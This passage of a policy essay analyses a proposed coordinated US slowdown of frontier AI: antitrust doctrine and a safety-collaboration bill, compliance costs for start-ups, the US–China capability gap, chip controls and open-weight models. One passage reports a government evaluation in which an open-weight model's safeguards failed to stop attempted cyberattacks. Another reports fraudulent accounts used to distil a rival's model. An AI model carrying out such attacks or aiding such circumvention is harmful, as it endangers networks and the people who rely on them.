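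The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway.

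The weeks of private talks may hurt the companies' defense more than the essay does, because a company can publicly want a slower industry without promising its rivals that it will slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement harmed them, which is harder because both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November.

### Ways to make coordination lawful

Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The doctrine covers most public campaigning for a slowdown, but it doesn't allow companies to carry out the slowdown themselves while they wait for an answer. Informal approval from officials doesn't allow it either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly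 approved. The White House accord of September might therefore give AI companies little protection if they used it to agree on a pace of development.

The table compares more reliable options, several of which come from Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

| Option | What it would do | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines from the antitrust agencies | Explain which kinds of cooperation the agencies accept | No |
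| Justice Department review of one plan | State whether the department intends to challenge it | No |
| Amended law on joint research | Apply the rule of reason to safety pauses and limit damages to the actual loss | No, but they would be less costly |
| Antitrust exemption | Protect cooperation against listed dangers | Yes, if the company meets the conditions |
| Law that imposes the slowdown | Make an agreement unnecessary | Largely, for companies that only obey it |

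The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told them that cooperation among AI companies can help competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may be true of sharing test results, but a pause is a much harder case.

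A bill in Congress is narrower than a general waiver. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July, alongside a House version. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to reduce certain dangers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers advised the sponsors, lists these dangers, which include help with weapons of mass destruction, theft or distillation by hostile states, the loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that increase such risks.

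A company would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay and prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce those dangers. The sponsors' summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), adds that price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal, so the leading companies could not use the Act to jointly cut off a start-up. Google supports the bill. Senators had also sought an exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

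These are serious safeguards, but the bill would protect joint delays in releasing models as well as in developing them. If all the leading companies held back their new models together, they could keep using them for research while everyone else waited, and no competitor would have a reason to release before the others. Congress could avoid widening the gap between internal and public models by protecting a joint delay only if the companies also stopped using the model internally.

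Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

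Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep people safe.

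Legislation is the best of these options for both competition and legal certainty. If a law such as SB 27 sets the pace of development, companies can obey it without negotiating with one another, and legislators can decide how newcomers are treated. An exemption from competition law would leave that decision to the leading companies. It could still be useful as a stopgap for sharing urgent warnings, since passing a law takes longer than building a dangerous model.

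### What rules cost a small developer

Compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. Suppose that audits, security and legal advice cost $20 million a year. That is about 0.04% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May, which was $47 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million, the threshold in California's SB 53, would spare the start-up, but a company just above the threshold would still spend 4% of its revenue, nearly a hundred times Anthropic's share.

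A sharp threshold also gives a growing company a reason to stop just below it. Legislators could instead phase in the duties, starting with incident reports and adding audits later. They could also pay for evaluators through a levy proportional to revenue, so Anthropic would pay 470 times as much as the start-up. If a public body hired the evaluators, they wouldn't depend on the company they inspect. That would also answer part of Karpf's objection.

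Legal uncertainty is another fixed cost. Just Security points out that start-ups are less able to afford lawyers to check whether they may talk to a competitor about a security problem. Start-ups also don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the group through which several of the largest developers share safety information. An exemption open to companies of every size could therefore help small developers more than large ones, provided the large ones let them join.

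A research-use cap could also create a barrier for start-ups. An established company can use its own older models until its newest one is old enough for research use. A start-up that has just reached the frontier may have nothing nearly as good from nine months earlier, and its rivals' terms may forbid it to use their models. A cap should therefore require companies to rent out models that are old enough for research use, at a fair price and without banning customers from competing with them. This would be a fairly small burden on the leader, because rivals still couldn't use its newest model for research. In the two-company example, the gap stops growing when both companies use the leader's older model.

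## Foreign developers and open-weight models

A US law could slow Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together, but not Moonshot AI in Beijing or Mistral in Paris. A US slowdown would therefore work somewhat like Howard's rule applied to countries, because the leading developers would slow down while their foreign followers continued. The US lead would shrink, which would ease the worry that one country will dominate the rest. But if the slowdown lasted long enough, another government could take the lead, and power might become just as concentrated under that government.

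### How far behind Chinese developers are

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the US lead over China at about four to eight months. Earlier measurements mostly agree. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated that V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind.

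CAISI estimates an ability θ for each AI model and a difficulty δ for each question, choosing the values that best fit the test results. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI then looks for the American model with the closest ability. For V4 Pro, that was GPT-5, which was eight months old. By the same estimates, the odds of solving a given task were about 12 times higher for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, than for V4 Pro.

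DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The choice of tests seems to explain much of the difference. On one mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%.

Reports that the gap has almost vanished may understate it. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. A lead of a few percent can still represent many months of progress if the tests are too easy to separate the best models.

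In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 briefly seemed to have closed the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. But by December, no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis' index, according to 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked 12th. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the previous version of the index, which Artificial Analysis replaced in late October. The new version has harder software and science tasks and more private questions, so part of the fall comes from the change of test. 祁 thinks the new version may be exposing a gap that older tests missed, and suspects that AI-assisted research is helping American companies pull ahead again.

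Four to eight months therefore looks like a reasonable estimate of the US lead in mid-2026, though the higher end has better support, and the lead may have grown since. All these figures are based on released models, so the lead in unreleased ones could be longer.

### How long the lead would survive a slowdown

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the US halted AI development, China would need about a year to catch up. That is longer than the current US lead because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms, and a halt would leave them with nothing new to learn from.

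Suppose the US is six months ahead and both countries now advance at the same speed. If China needs 12 months to make six months' worth of progress after a US halt, it must be working at half its usual speed. Under a milder limit, suppose the US loses only a share *s* of its speed and China loses half as much. The lead then shrinks by *s*/2 months every month, so it lasts 6 ÷ (*s*/2) = 12/*s* months. The 12% and 42% slowdowns in the table are the earlier estimates for a nine-month research-use cap.

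| US slowdown | Months until China catches up, if it learns nothing from the US | Months until China catches up, if half its progress depends on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 | 12 |
| 42% | 14 | 29 |
| 12% | 50 | 100 |

In every row of the last column, the US has lost 12 months of progress by the time China catches up, whether it stops for one year or slows slightly for eight. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks the US can gain at most a year or so by acting alone. A mild limit might gain much less time before AI became dangerous.

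The calculation also suggests that limiting foreign access could make it easier to slow down at home. If Chinese developers could learn nothing from American companies, they would work at half speed whatever the US did. The US could then slow by half and keep its six-month lead. But if it cut off foreign access without slowing down, its lead would grow by half a month every month, which could increase American dominance.

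### How capabilities spread abroad

Access limits close only some of the routes by which a capability reaches foreign developers.

| Route | What would narrow it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and ordinary use of US models | Withholding models, blocking uses, checking customers | Work through resellers and false accounts |
| Published methods | Keeping research secret | Ideas that employees take to new jobs |
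| Stolen weights | Better security | Theft by insiders or very capable spies |
| Open-weight releases | Stopping future releases | Every copy already downloaded |

Distillation is the route that developers have tried hardest to close. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's coding and reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of under 700 each, so any one of them could easily pass for a busy programmer's account.

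Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, but resellers there offer it for as little as a tenth of the list price. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Fable 5's safeguards might make it "nearly impossible" for Chinese developers to use Anthropic's newest model to speed up their work. In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that blocks by Anthropic and OpenAI had helped delay major Chinese models.

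Limiting access to a model does not stop people from stealing it, and a model that its developer has never sold may be the one most worth stealing. Access limits also don't stop methods from leaking, which happens even at companies that try to keep them secret.

A slowdown doesn't close any of these routes either, but it leaves less to copy or steal. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against thieves working for a government. If the companies race to superhuman AI without fixing their security, China could have the same AI almost immediately. The group therefore thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security might leave the US with a larger lead when it matters most.

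A domestic research limit could also help foreign developers if its designers didn't plan for them. Under a nine-month cap, Anthropic's researchers would have to give up Fable 5.2, while a company in Beijing could try to use it through a reseller. Howard's rule goes further, since "everyone else" includes Moonshot. A US research limit therefore probably needs some block on frontier work by foreign rivals. Otherwise, those rivals would benefit from both a slower leader and a better research assistant.

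But blocking all outsiders also hurts Mistral, foreign universities and American start-ups. Blocking by country would be narrower but would need reliable checks on who the users are, which Anthropic lacked when the June export order barred foreigners from Fable 5. That order also gave friendly governments a reason to want AI that Washington can't switch off.

### Chips and China's own controls

US export controls on chips limit research directly by making computing power scarce. They resemble a compute limit that applies only to developers who are behind, so on their own they increase the American lead.

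Chinese developers had partly avoided the controls by renting American chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Suppliers will need a licence to send US chips to a foreign data centre that offers companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s.

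US restrictions could delay Chinese models by months. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and developers have a reason to blame delays on the US government. But Tencent said publicly in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) estimates that the models could fall up to nine months behind.

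Chip controls can't stop Chinese engineers from doing more with fewer chips. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro cost less to run than a similarly capable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chips, so they may slow Chinese developers now but leave the United States with less influence over them later.

On October 16, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers running a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already published in open-source releases or papers, and China also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, developers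 must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse, but the draft could give officials influence over future open-weight releases. American customers who choose a Chinese open-weight model to avoid depending on Anthropic or the White House could then depend on the Chinese government for their next upgrade.

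### Open weights as a check on power

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't raise the price, add a hidden safeguard or cut them off, and a government can't make the developer do so. An open-weight model therefore limits how much any company can hold outsiders back by restricting its own models. If Fable 5.2 refuses to help someone with frontier development, they can use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. A court or an opposition party would also have a capable AI that no company executive or president could take away.

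The value of this check depends on how far the open models lag behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI, they lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, which corresponds to eight points on its index. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months to gain, so the four-month figure may slightly understate the lag.

Three releases from late 2026 show both the strength of the field and its limits:

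- *Kimi K3.1 Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot posted its weights on November 4. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it matched an American closed model within 93 days.
- *Mistral Large 4* has a trillion parameters. Mistral released its weights in late October, according to The Next Web, which gives Europe a large open model of its own.
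- *Ergo* came out on December 1. Amazon presents it as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's coding test it passed 65% of tasks, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Developers in China, France and the United States release open-weight models, so no single government can stop all such releases. But few people can run the largest models themselves. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 H100 chips. Compression can reduce that considerably, but most users will still rent computers from a cloud company. They can choose among several cloud companies, which is better than depending on the one company that owns a model. Open models aren't always cheap to use. Artificial Analysis (2026) found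 that Kimi K3 cost about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, at around $1, while V4 Pro cost four cents.

Training a new open model takes far more computing power than running an existing one, so the supply of near-frontier open models depends on a few rich companies that see some advantage in giving them away. Amazon sells computing power and is a major investor in Anthropic, so Ergo is not a fully independent check on the leading developers. If Moonshot or Amazon stopped releasing weights, people would keep the old models but fall further behind each month. Open models would also be a weaker check if AI research accelerated sharply, because a seven-month-old model might then be of little use against the newest one.

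Open weights can't be recalled, which protects criminals as well as legitimate users. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On another test, the American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

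So far, open models have lagged well behind in the kind of hacking that made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview, but defenders may have only months to prepare. According to The Decoder, the UK institute estimates that open models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and calls the danger "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that finds a serious problem after releasing weights can publish a safer version, but it can't make users switch to it.

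Open weights are a good check on a company that charges too much, excludes competitors or weakens its product, but a poor way to deal with capabilities that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Testing models thoroughly before releasing their weights, and withholding only those with such capabilities, would keep most of the benefit. But a US rule requiring this would not bind foreign developers such as Moonshot, and a long pause in the US would give foreign open models time to catch up with the leading American models. That would do more than most domestic rules to end the leading companies' advantage, but it would also make their most dangerous capabilities permanently available to everyone.

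### The case for and against acting alone

Supporters can argue for a US slowdown even if China doesn't copy it. The AI Futures Project's main argument is that the US lead leaves room to slow down for a while and then speed up again if China gets too close. The US could use the time for safety research and for protecting weights from theft. American officials would also learn how to run such a policy, which would help if an international agreement became possible later. The group hopes that China might slow down too, since its government also wants AI to be safe, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both countries have expressed concern.

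The plan to speed up again is the weakest part. CAISI can test Chinese models only once it has access to them, and a company or army preparing to overtake the US would have strong reason to keep its best model secret. Training a new American model also takes months. If AI was already speeding up Chinese research by then, the US might be unable to recover a lead that had taken a year to lose.

Critics also worry about who would take the lead. Kimi K3 will attempt attacks, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes less care than the leading American ones. China's government also lacks the competitive elections and independent courts that might restrain an American president with exclusive access to the best AI. Someone who fears a concentration of power should therefore care which government gets the lead.

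A US lead doesn't protect Americans from their own government or companies, and a Chinese rival of equal strength wouldn't either. Competition between countries limits what each can do to the other, but it can also weaken the limits on power within each country, because leaders can use the race to justify secrecy and emergency powers.

The case for acting alone is therefore strongest for a short slowdown at a dangerous stage, combined with chip controls and much better security. It is weaker for an early, open-ended slowdown, which might use up the lead before the extra time was most valuable. The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now or wait until AI can fully automate software engineering, although they all support trying a moderate version immediately. Congress could also write the law so that the limit relaxes under certain conditions,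 for example if CAISI found that a Chinese model had come within two months of the American frontier. This would reassure people who fear losing the race, but secret models might be even closer, so the threshold would have to leave enough time to restart.
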